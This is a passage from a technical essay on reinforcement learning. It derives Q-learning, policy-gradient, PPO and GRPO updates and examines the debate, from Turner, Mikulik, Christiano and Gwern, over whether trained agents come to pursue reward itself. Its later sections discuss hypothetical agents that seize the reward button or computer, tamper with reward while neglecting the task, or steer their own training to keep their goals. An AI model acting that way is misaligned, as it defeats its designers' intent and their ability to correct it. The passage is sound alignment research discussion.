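The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket measures how far the estimate violates the Bellman equation on this one step, and the step size α sets what fraction of the violation to remove. Suppose the current estimate is 0.9, the reward is 0, the best next action is estimated at 0.6, and there is no discount. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.75.

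DeepMind's Atari-playing system, DQN (deep Q-network), replaces the table with a neural network that takes recent screen images and outputs one number for each action. Gradient descent reduces the square of the bracketed term. Because both the estimate and its target come from the network, DQN calculates the target with an older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't change at every step. When it plays, DQN takes the action with the highest number, apart from occasional random moves.

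The mechanistic reading therefore holds for DQN by design. DQN selects actions by comparing estimates of future reward, and raising one action's estimate far enough makes DQN choose that action. But the reading holds in a weaker form than for AlphaGo, because DQN does not look ahead and has no separate place where a programmer could change what counts as a good outcome.

### Deriving the policy gradient

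Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the expected return:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over the trajectories τ

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, R(τ) is its return, and p(τ) is its probability when the network has weights θ. Changing the weights changes the probabilities and leaves the returns alone, so the slope of J is Σ R(τ) · ∂p(τ)/∂θ. Nobody can add this up over every possible trajectory. But ∂p/∂θ equals p · ∂ log p/∂θ, which turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces:

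∂J/∂θ = E[ R(τ) · ∂ log p(τ)/∂θ ]

The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the chances of the environment's responses, and the policy's probabilities for its own actions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights. That leaves:

∂J/∂θ = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ ], with the inner sum over the steps of the trajectory

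REINFORCE, a method from 1992, runs the policy, calculates the quantity in the bracket and moves the weights by a small multiple of it. It doesn't need value estimates, the Bellman equation or knowledge of how the environment works.

A network that chooses between left and right can give each action a score, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of the exponentials. If both logits are 0, each action has probability 0.5. Suppose the network then goes left and receives a reward of 1. The slope of log π(left) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to the left logit and −0.5 with respect to the right logit. With a step size of 1, the left logit rises to 0.5, the right logit falls to −0.5, and the probability of going left rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

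If the reward were 2 instead, each logit would move by 1 and the probability would reach 0.88. If it were 0, nothing would change. The reward scales the update but is not an input to the network, which receives only the state. (Designers can add past rewards as an input, but the standard methods don't.) Alex Turner's thesis about what trained systems want starts from this feature of the update rule.

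### Critics and group averages

REINFORCE's updates are noisy. If going right earns no reward in the example, the left logit rises by 0.5 when the program goes left and doesn't change when it goes right, an average of 0.25. Subtracting the expected reward, 0.5, as a baseline removes this noise here. Going left then counts as +0.5 and going right as −0.5, and both raise the left logit by 0.25.

The ideal quantity to multiply by is the advantage, the value of the chosen action minus the value of the state. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The widely used method PPO (proximal policy optimization) is one of them, and it also limits how far each update can move the policy. It begins with the error in the Bellman equation at each step t:

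δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the averaging form of the equation, since the critic estimates how well the current policy will do, not how well the best one would. PPO estimates the advantage as δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose a language model is solving a maths problem, and the critic's estimate of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after one line of working. With λ = 0, the line gets an advantage of 0.3. With λ = 1 and no discount, the intermediate estimates cancel, and if the final answer is correct the line gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Shen and colleagues explain that a low λ reduces noise but passes the critic's mistakes on to the policy.

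After training, an engineer can delete the critic, and the policy will choose exactly as before.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for language models, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward in the critic's place, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. The usual version then divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive constant, therefore doesn't change the update. The same changes to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function produce an equivalent one. But if all eight answers are correct, the update is zero, however much the designers value a correct answer.

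The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Part the Bellman equation plays in training | Does the finished system use a value estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, DQN | supplies the target, with the best next action | yes, to pick each action |
| PPO | helps to estimate advantages, with the policy's own next actions | no |
| REINFORCE | none | no |
| GRPO | none | no |
| AlphaGo Zero | none directly | yes, in its search |

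According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning and agentic systems learn without a value network, which avoids the need for a second model as large as the policy. If such a system estimates how good outcomes are, those estimates must have formed inside the policy, even though the training code doesn't specify them.

### Critics that miss the true value

Where a critic exists, its estimates may be far from the true values. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested PPO and a related method on simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, the critic fitted its training target closely, even on new data, but was off by about 50% from the true value. This is possible because the target is the critic's own previous estimate plus a correction, so the critic can match the target well while both remain wrong.

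The critic was still useful. Ilyas and colleagues describe its "sole purpose" as reducing variance, and agents trained without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward. The two-action example shows how a wrong baseline can help. If the critic estimates 0.8 instead of 0.5, going left raises the left logit by 0.1 and going right raises it by 0.4. The average is still 0.25, and the updates vary less than they would without a baseline.

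Language models show the same gap. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the true value of each step in a model's reasoning by running 256 continuations from it and averaging the results. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to only 65%. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at identifying the best of several next steps.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a more specific fault, which they call value flattening. Within one answer, the true chance of success often rises or falls sharply at a particular line, while the critic's estimate barely moves. As the critic got better at telling good answers from bad ones overall, its estimates varied less within each answer. They saw similar smoothing in FrozenLake, a small maze game where they could compare the critic's estimates with the correct values, and it got worse as the maze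 grew.

Part of their explanation is a piece of algebra. With no discount, λ = 1 and a reward R only at the end, every position in an answer has the same target, R. If v₁ to v_T are the critic's estimates along the answer and v̄ is their mean, then:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so the loss appears to penalise any variation. This can't be the whole cause of the flattening, because over many answers the correct values still give the lowest loss. Suppose a problem has a 0.2 chance of success at the start. A quarter of attempts then reach an idea that raises the chance to 0.8, and in the rest it drops to zero. A critic with the correct values at both points has an average loss of 0.10, while one that always estimates 0.2 has a loss of 0.16. The flattening must therefore arise because real training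 doesn't reach that minimum. Li and colleagues suggest a second cause of this kind, which is that updates at one position also move the estimates at neighbouring positions because they share nearly all their text.

They tested the explanation by training the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answers, and the policy also improved. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries another remedy, a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a number.

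The correct values also change during training, because the policy changes. *TPPO* (2026) shows that PPO's critic estimates the success rate of the policy that produced the data. The same half-finished proof might therefore have a value of 0.3 early in training and 0.8 later.

### Does the usual update climb anything?

A second gap is in the policy update. When designers discount the return, the exact gradient contains the discount twice. One factor reduces the weight of later rewards in judging an action, and another, γᵗ, reduces the weight of the whole update at step t. With γ = 0.99, the update for the 101st action should count 0.37 times as much as the update for the first. Most programs omit γᵗ because keeping it would mean learning very little from late steps.

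Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective. They proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent can stop or continue to the second, and in the second it can take a reward of 1 or get nothing. Let p₁ be the probability of continuing and p₂ the probability of taking the reward, with a separate weight controlling each. Let p₁′ and p₂′ be the slopes of these probabilities with respect to their weights. The update moves the weights in proportion to:

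first weight: γ · p₁′ · p₂

second weight: p₁ · p₂′

If these were the slopes of one function, the effect of the second weight on the first slope would equal the effect of the first weight on the second slope. The two effects are γ · p₁′ · p₂′ and p₁′ · p₂′, which are equal only when γ is 1. When γ is not 1, some closed paths through these two weights would be uphill on balance, which can't happen with the slopes of a single function. No single score fits these slopes, then, just as none fits the circular preferences for fruit.

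The update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, one weight sets the probability of action 1 in every state, and γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing action 1 gives a total of 99, and always choosing action 2 gives −99. The discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, also favours action 1. But the usual update gives both states full weight, and the second state pushes the policy towards action 2 twice as hard as the first pushes it towards action 1, so training leads to action 2.

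All eight popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed leave out the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers acknowledges the omission. In an October 2026 revision, they explain that the theorem covers the exact update summed over an episode, not every complete algorithm. PPO, for instance, can follow the true gradient of a substitute objective on each batch of data, although that objective changes with the next batch. In some environments, the update without the outer factor is still a gradient.

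Other work suggests that the practical danger is smaller. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the update still reaches the best policy when each state has its own adjustable probabilities. That condition excludes the worst-policy example, in which one weight controls every state. Neural networks do share weights between states, but the paper shows that the mismatch for them shrinks as γ approaches 1. Li and colleagues train language models without a discount, so the problem does not arise there.

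A record of rising reward is better evidence for the training reading than the name of the algorithm. An update can raise expected reward without following its gradient, and a method that follows the gradient in theory may follow it badly in practice. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradient estimates from a normal amount of data, about 2,000 steps, correlated poorly, and sometimes not at all, with the true gradient, even though the agents' rewards kept rising.

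### Consistent estimates that are wrong

The third gap concerns Bellman consistency. Since a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation in every state is correct for the given reward, it is tempting to conclude that one which nearly satisfies it must be nearly correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that this doesn't follow. Let Δ be the error in an estimated value, at one step and at the next. The violation of the Bellman equation, called the Bellman error, is then:

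Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ · expected Δ(next)

Errors in the same direction at successive states mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A value function that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low at each state also has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, although it is a hundred times more accurate.

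The problem is worse when data are missing. Suppose every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero, and the data contain only one step, from state A to state B. If a network gives A the value C and B the value C/γ, the Bellman equation holds exactly for that step, however large C is.

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for the same effect on simulated robots. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which, like DQN, holds the target fixed while it adjusts the estimate. On a simulated humanoid, with data from a very noisy version of the policy they wanted to evaluate, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%. The Bellman error was more informative about the error in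 the values when the data came from the policy itself and the estimates being compared were trained by the same method.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) notes that even the exact Bellman error at one state need not determine the value error there, which also depends on the errors at the states that follow. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites an older result by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that two environments can produce identical observations and rewards but different Bellman errors, so in general nobody can estimate the error from such data alone.

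KataGo's losses to the adversary have this form. Suppose its estimate stays at 0.99 for 50 moves when the game is already lost, then drops to 0. The estimate is wrong by 0.99 for all 50 moves, but the Bellman equation fails at only one step, so the average Bellman error is about 0.02.

### Is a learned value an estimate, or all the utility there is?

Calling a learned value wrong assumes that it is meant to estimate something. For AlphaGo, the natural candidate is the chance of winning. On this view, the value of an unfinished game derives from a utility function over finished games.

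The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski disputes that order in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against a view he calls reductive utility. It holds that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, that its utility function assigns a number to each such state, and that a computer could calculate the number to any desired accuracy. The last requirement seems reasonable, because an agent has to be able to use its utilities.

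Requiring a utility function to be computable excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever push a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program could examine a complete history day by day and output 10 when it found the push. But if you never push the button, the program runs forever, because no finite number of days can show that you never will.

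Demski's alternative uses the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which attaches utilities to events, such as "it rains tomorrow", and does not need complete worlds at all. The utilities must fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then:

U(A or B) = [ P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

This condition doesn't require the agent to calculate one side from the other, or to start from fully described worlds. In the button case, the agent needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a 0.1 probability of never pushing and spreads the other 0.9 over the coming days, with half of that on the first day, a quarter on the second and so on. Its expected utility starts at 8, falls to about 0.6 after three days without a push, and reaches about −5.6 after five. The agent can calculate each of these numbers, although no program can calculate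 the underlying function for every history.

Demski's condition is also closely related to the Bellman equation. If A and B are the agent's possible next observations, the condition requires its current utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its utilities after A and after B. This is the averaging form of the equation, with no discount and no reward before the end. Learned values that satisfied it would count as coherent preferences on Demski's account, whether or not there was an underlying utility function over complete outcomes.

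One reviewer of the essay found its argument weak. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n only if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Moving from worlds to events therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate its utilities. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and wanted the essay to explain what language describes the events and how utilities change with new observations. Demski later conceded that the essay had combined separate points, and that the reductive view doesn't require computability.

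In the comments, a reader objected that people constantly pursue goals they can't evaluate. A company director, for example, relies on cached valuations (rough stored judgements of what things are worth) rather than calculating total profit under each option. Somebody who finds a $100 bill picks it up without planning how to spend it. Demski agreed that the argument for computability was weak, but explained why people still find it tempting. In a program like AlphaGo, cached valuations are approximate evaluations learned from feedback, and the feedback requires someone or something to compute the real utility at some point. AlphaGo's code can always score a finished game, even before the program has learned to judge a middlegame.

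The reply is correct about Go, but it locates the utility function in the training process. AlphaGo Zero's network keeps only the learned values, so a change in the scoring rule would hardly affect its opening play. The reply also depends on outcomes that a program can score. When companies train language models on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and PPO trains the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. Feedback requires only some judgement of the cases that come up, and nobody in this process computes the utility of a complete outcome.

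An experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* shows the two roles of a learned value. The researchers took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, froze it, recalibrated it and continued training the policy with the critic's estimate as the only reward. When they rounded the estimate to pass or fail, the policy did as well as one that learned from checked answers, at a limit of 5,120 tokens (fragments of text) per answer. When they used the estimate as a continuous score, the policy first overtook ordinary PPO and then lost its gain. Because a program can check maths answers, the researchers could tell that pursuing the frozen critic's estimate had stopped improving them, even though the critic was the only utility in that training loop. With a model of human preferences, they would have had to ask people again.

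## The dispute over whether trained systems maximise reward

Once training ends, a policy trained by PPO runs without its critic or any reward. It chooses actions like those that earned a lot of reward in the past. Many people expect that a very capable system of this kind would still pursue reward, if necessary by seizing the button or computer that issues it. Others think this confuses how a system came about with what it aims at.

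### Optimised for reward, or optimising for it

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, uses two examples to show that a system optimised for something need not aim at it. Evolution selected humans for replication, and humans are good at it, but few people care about replication for its own sake. If they did, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular. A bottle cap is a simpler case, since manufacturers have heavily optimised it for its purpose but it has no aims. A trained network might resemble the human, the bottle cap or neither.

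The essay is an informal companion to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the term "mesa-optimisation" for cases where a trained network is itself an optimiser. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely to mean whatever goal a system pursues, and does not suggest that such systems must maximise expected utility.

Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and in training the exit door is always red. Engineers then freeze the policy and test it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still reach the exit, walk into walls, or go skilfully to a red object in every maze. The training reward is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

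Mikulik also argues that a policy cannot be pursuing the reward function, because it has no direct access to it. At best, the policy contains an accurate representation of what the designers reward. The argument holds for the standard set-up, but not if designers give the network past rewards as an input. It also does not rule out a policy that has learned the concept of reward elsewhere.

### Turner's two claims

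Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, credits Mikulik's essay and goes further. Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not a kind of utility function.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. For example, a robot might learn to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does so. A reward optimiser would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor, whereas a robot that cared about clearing rubbish would keep doing so after someone had disconnected the button. Since the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

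The main argument for the first claim comes from the update rule, in which reward only scales a change to the weights. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its pleasant associations. While the robot is putting rubbish away, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens computations about those things. The rule itself doesn't create thoughts about the button. The essay first said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew that as a general description and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

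To illustrate the argument, suppose a very small network decides whether to reach for an object by adding up the weights of the cues it detects and turning the sum into a probability. One cue is rubbish in view, and another is a person ready to press the button. All the weights start at 0, so the network reaches half the time. If it reaches and earns a reward of 1, a policy gradient step of size 1 raises the weight of every detected cue by 0.5. If the network has no detector for the person, that weight doesn't change. If the room is blue and the network detects blue walls, the weight for blue walls rises too. Turner uses a blue room to make the same point. Early training could in principle produce thoughts about reward, but it could equally produce thoughts about blue walls, which nobody worries about.

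A second argument concerns exploration. Some methods, such as value iteration, are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but only if the learner keeps updating its estimate for every action in every state. Turner writes that if people learned like that, an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force everyone to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself, so it may never learn what the button does.

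In the comments, Turner applied this to an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and then meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Suppose it can either enter the maze or pick another raspberry, and enters with probability p. The slope of its expected reward, with respect to the logit for entering, is:

p(1 − p) × (100 − 1)

The slope is 24.75 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = one in a million. At p = 0 it is zero, however large the blueberry's reward. Turner argued that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would change its goals could keep p at 0. The researcher Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict the effects of its own training could also predict the reward, and so would go for the blueberry. Cannell's reply works if the agent chooses actions by their predicted reward, as many planning programs do. It is weaker if the agent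 knows about the reward but doesn't choose actions that way, just as many people know heroin is pleasurable but don't seek it.

Turner makes the same point about the button. An agent that cares about clearing up rubbish and understands its own training will foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. It therefore has a reason not to press.

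The obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that selecting for something doesn't in general produce agents that optimise for it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the exit is the only rewarded place and the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, exits or red things. The argument from selection is therefore incomplete, though its conclusion could still be true. Turner allows that capable agents may value reward somewhat, as some people do, and makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward.

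The best evidence for the second claim, that reward is not a utility function, is reward shaping. A designer may add a bonus for captured stones to speed up learning, without valuing captures themselves. Turner therefore prefers to call reward a reinforcement schedule. But a designer can also use reward to express a preference. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss ranks the results of a Go game as a utility function would, and Bowling and colleagues proved the general conditions under which this is possible. Designers can use the same numbers to say what they want and to scale the updates in training.

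### Would gradient descent find reward-seeking?

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that a system that understands the world well tends to score higher by choosing actions because they will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. In his view, gradient descent should therefore move the system towards choosing actions for their reward over time. He thought the higher score was already a strong reason to expect this, and that Turner needed to name a specific obstacle.

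Limited exploration could be an obstacle only if reward always matched task completion in ordinary training. In practice it often doesn't, because reward signals are imperfect. The small network shows the effect once it has a detector for an attentive person. Suppose a batch contains two episodes in which it reaches for rubbish. In one, the person is paying attention and presses the button. In the other, the person is looking away and doesn't press it. With a baseline of 0.5, the first episode counts as +0.5 and raises both weights by 0.25. The second counts as −0.5 and lowers the weight for rubbish by 0.25. Overall, the weight for rubbish is unchanged and the weight for an attentive person has risen by 0.25, without the network ever trying the button.

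Lukas Finnveden made a similar argument about human feedback. If the ratings always differ slightly from what the developers want, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes, who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, answered that a small advantage need not determine which policy training produces, because other features of training, such as a penalty on complexity, may favour a different one. He also thought that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion match in the first episodes, the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that wants to complete the task, and is by then clever enough to understand its situation, might avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

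Turner replied that gradient descent works on what the network already computes. An agent that must turn right at an exit but not at a wall has to tell exits from walls, so training will develop features for that. The agent has no similar need for a feature representing where the reward is stored in a computer's memory. Christiano had anticipated this kind of argument, pointing out that the language model GPT-3 also began with no representation of what words mean, yet gradient descent produced one. Turner thought the comparison imperfect because a language model's training signal specifies exactly which word was correct, whereas reward only grades the action taken.

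Christiano also gave the example of humans little weight, because much goes on in human brains besides learning from reward. Richard Ngo, who had reached a similar view of reward before Turner's essay, thought the essay's claims were too strong. He agreed that reward shapes an agent's goals without defining them, but thought improving the reward is still one of the few effective ways developers can influence those goals.

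Much of this depends on what the network can represent when reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 essay noted that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways Turner had not yet analysed. In 2025 Turner added a note to the answer about the blue room, acknowledging that the answer didn't take this into account. A model trained on text about tests, graders and reward functions can contain computations about reward from the first episode, and training on human feedback may well reinforce them. In the small network, this corresponds to having the detector for an attentive person from the start. Turner kept the rest of the argument but wrote that the question is an empirical one.

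Training on varied tasks may also favour reward-seeking. Suppose a batch contains one episode from each of ten different tasks. A cue specific to one task gets one update, while a cue for what the grader rewards can get ten. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) develops it. It compares the effect to the way language models learn general patterns that help with many texts rather than memorising each one. It also gives two reasons for doubt. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motivations could earn just as much reward as a general one. And current models often finish training without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour than the selection argument implies.

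### The exchange over AlphaZero

In September 2023 Turner added a notice that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent does not use a model of its environment to look ahead. This scope excludes AlphaZero, but Turner defended the thesis for AlphaZero too, in an exchange with the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

Turner pointed out that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions and then improves its evaluations by search. The whole system might still aim at something that correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger", rather than the reward signal itself. Turner would accept that reward was the target if most of the system's power came from searching over the true reward directly.

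Gwern replied that tree search does maximise reward in the long run. Given enough time, it expands the complete game tree, in which every finished game carries its true reward, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. If capturing a piece leads to a loss, the search eventually reaches that loss and stops choosing the capture. Gwern regards the network as only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from repeating work, and argues that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. Gwern also cited the way such programs give up points to secure a win when they are ahead.

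Who is right depends on how much of the game the search can reach. In simple chess endgames, search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes because it soon reached captures, checkmates and draws. In the opening of a Go game, the search tree ends long before the game does, and nearly every number in it comes from the network. Search may fail to correct those numbers in any realistic time. KataGo lost most of its games against the adversary even when it searched far longer than in normal play.

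In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, DeepMind researchers Orseau and Munos (2024) calculate how long the search can take to find the highest reward. They analyse a chain of 20 choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and the reward keeps falling to 0 at the last step. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. Until the search has reached the reward of 1, the average result of continuing is always at least 0.05 below what it could get by stopping, so only the exploration bonus can lead it further along the chain.

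Let m be the number of visits to one position on the chain and m′ the number of visits to the next. If continuing is to have the higher score, its bonus must make up the difference of 1/20. With an exploration constant of 4 and equal priors of ½, the bonus is 2√m / (m′ + 1), which leads to:

m ≥ (m′ / 40)²

If a position has had 3,200 visits, the one before it must have had at least 6,400, and the three before that at least 25,600, 409,600 and about 105 million. The search needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations over the whole chain before it first finds the reward of 1. A program that tried every sequence of 20 choices would need about a million.

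The result extends Coquelin and Munos (2007), *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, which found the same problem in UCT, an older search rule. The total reward that UCT loses through bad choices eventually grows only logarithmically, but it can take astronomically long to reach that point.

The chain is an artificial worst case. Orseau and Munos assume that the search has no learned values, that its priors favour neither action, and that it doesn't record which branches it has finished. A good network would remove the problem by assigning a high value to continuing. AlphaZero's strength therefore depends on its network directing the search to the right places, which was Turner's point. We can't predict what a program will do in a match from the fact that its search converges after 10²⁰⁰ simulations.

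Turner's other suggestion, that the network may track something other than winning, has less support. The network learned its values from the results of games. In most of the losses researchers have examined, the engine's estimate of who was winning was wrong, and there is little sign that the engines chose captures over wins. AlphaZero therefore maximises an estimate of its chance of winning, and the true reward corrects that estimate wherever the search can reach the end of the game.

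Turner's definition of a reward optimiser is hard to apply to Go, because no move earns the reward without winning. Reversing the scoring rule after training would separate reward from winning, but the program would then choose moves that earn the new reward only near the end of a game, where its search could reach it. By Turner's definition, the same program would be a reward optimiser in some positions and not in others. It would never tamper with the scoring code, because its search tree contains only legal moves, however long it searches.

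### A learner inside the trained network

Gwern's second reply addresses the methods that Turner's restricted claim still covers. A model-free method can train a network that itself learns from reward while it runs, even with its weights frozen.

The example is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay out with different probabilities. REINFORCE trains a simple network that has no input and outputs a choice of arm. The left arm pays better, so the network learns to choose left. If training stops and the arms' payout probabilities are then swapped, the network continues to choose left. This is because it learned an action that had earned reward, and reward is not its target. If training resumes, the network unlearns its preference for left only slowly.

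Now suppose the same method trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network sees its past choices and rewards, and the arms swap from time to time during training. After a swap, the network chooses the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the right one. It does this without any change to its weights, because it has learned a procedure for following reward.

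Five is a reasonable number. Suppose one arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and a swap has a chance of one in a thousand. The odds that the arms have just swapped start at 1 to 999. Each failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so it multiplies the odds by 4. After four failures in a row the odds are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999, just enough to make changing arms the better bet. (This ignores the small chance of another swap along the way.)

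Experiments support the main claim. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained recurrent networks with an actor-critic method on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each lasting 100 pulls, then froze the weights. On new bandits, the best of these networks lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the optimal method, Gittins indices. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

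In another experiment, the payout probabilities changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The frozen network adjusted its learning speed to suit each episode. A third experiment had eleven arms and five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1 but revealed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull the informative arm first, giving up immediate reward for a higher total. A network that only repeated whatever had just paid would not do this.

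Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of planning. In this task, the first action usually leads to room B and occasionally to room C, and the second action does the reverse. Suppose the agent takes the second action, happens to land in B and finds a reward there. A learner that repeats successful actions will take the second action again, but one that understands the layout will switch to the first, which reaches B more often. The network behaved like the learner that understands the layout, though the researchers caution that other explanations are possible.

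Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with ideal players, which update their beliefs perfectly and act on them to get the most reward. On two-armed bandits, the networks trained by policy gradient earned almost exactly as much as the ideal players. The team also learned a mapping between the internal states of the networks and those of the ideal players, and found that corresponding states led to similar choices. This suggests that the network keeps something equivalent to a record of each arm's successes and failures. The mapping between states is weaker evidence than the similar choices, because it often worked about as well for untrained networks.

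These results show that a training method that does not plan or represent reward can still produce networks that do. Both sides cite evolution. Turner points out that selection for fitness did not produce creatures that pursue fitness, and Gwern points out that a process without foresight produced creatures that plan.

The bandit leaves Turner's main question open, however, because reward and task completion are the same thing in it. The recurrent network also depends on receiving its past rewards as input, which language models don't receive in standard training. The network follows the reward shown in its input. If engineers changed that number after training so that the worse arm appeared to give more reward, the frozen network would choose the worse arm, even if the true rewards had not changed. This behaviour is quite different from that of an agent that understands how its training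 works and tries to control it.

The switch also does not by itself show that the network is weighing probabilities. Gwern notes that once the network has solved the problem, a programmer could replace it with a short rule that changes arms when recent rewards are too low. The rule and the network would behave alike on the original problem, but they would differ if the payouts became more variable, because a good learner should then wait longer before changing arms and the rule would not. The experiment with fast and slow changes tests for this kind of difference, and its results favour a flexible learner over a fixed rule.

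### Words and predictions

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the report by Hubinger and colleagues, asked Turner what would change if people called the reward function an objective but agreed that it affects the agent only through updates. Turner answered that the word misleads people about training, but named no difference in what the agent would do. The argument over whether AlphaZero "cares about" reward is similar. Both sides can agree that its network misjudges some positions, that more search corrects many of these errors, and that the network's values came from reward. Gwern describes the system by what it would do with unlimited search, while Turner describes it by what mostly determines its moves in a real game.

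Another forum member restated the first claim more narrowly, saying that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. Gwern could accept this, having argued that the result depends on the system, its data and how long it trains. But this claim is much weaker than Turner's original prediction that reward will not be the main goal of very capable agents. The same forum member added that the researchers who design training algorithms want policies that maximise reward, so they keep the methods that produce them. Better algorithms should therefore produce policies that look more like reward maximisers. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to make reward a goal of the policies, a disagreement that future systems could settle.

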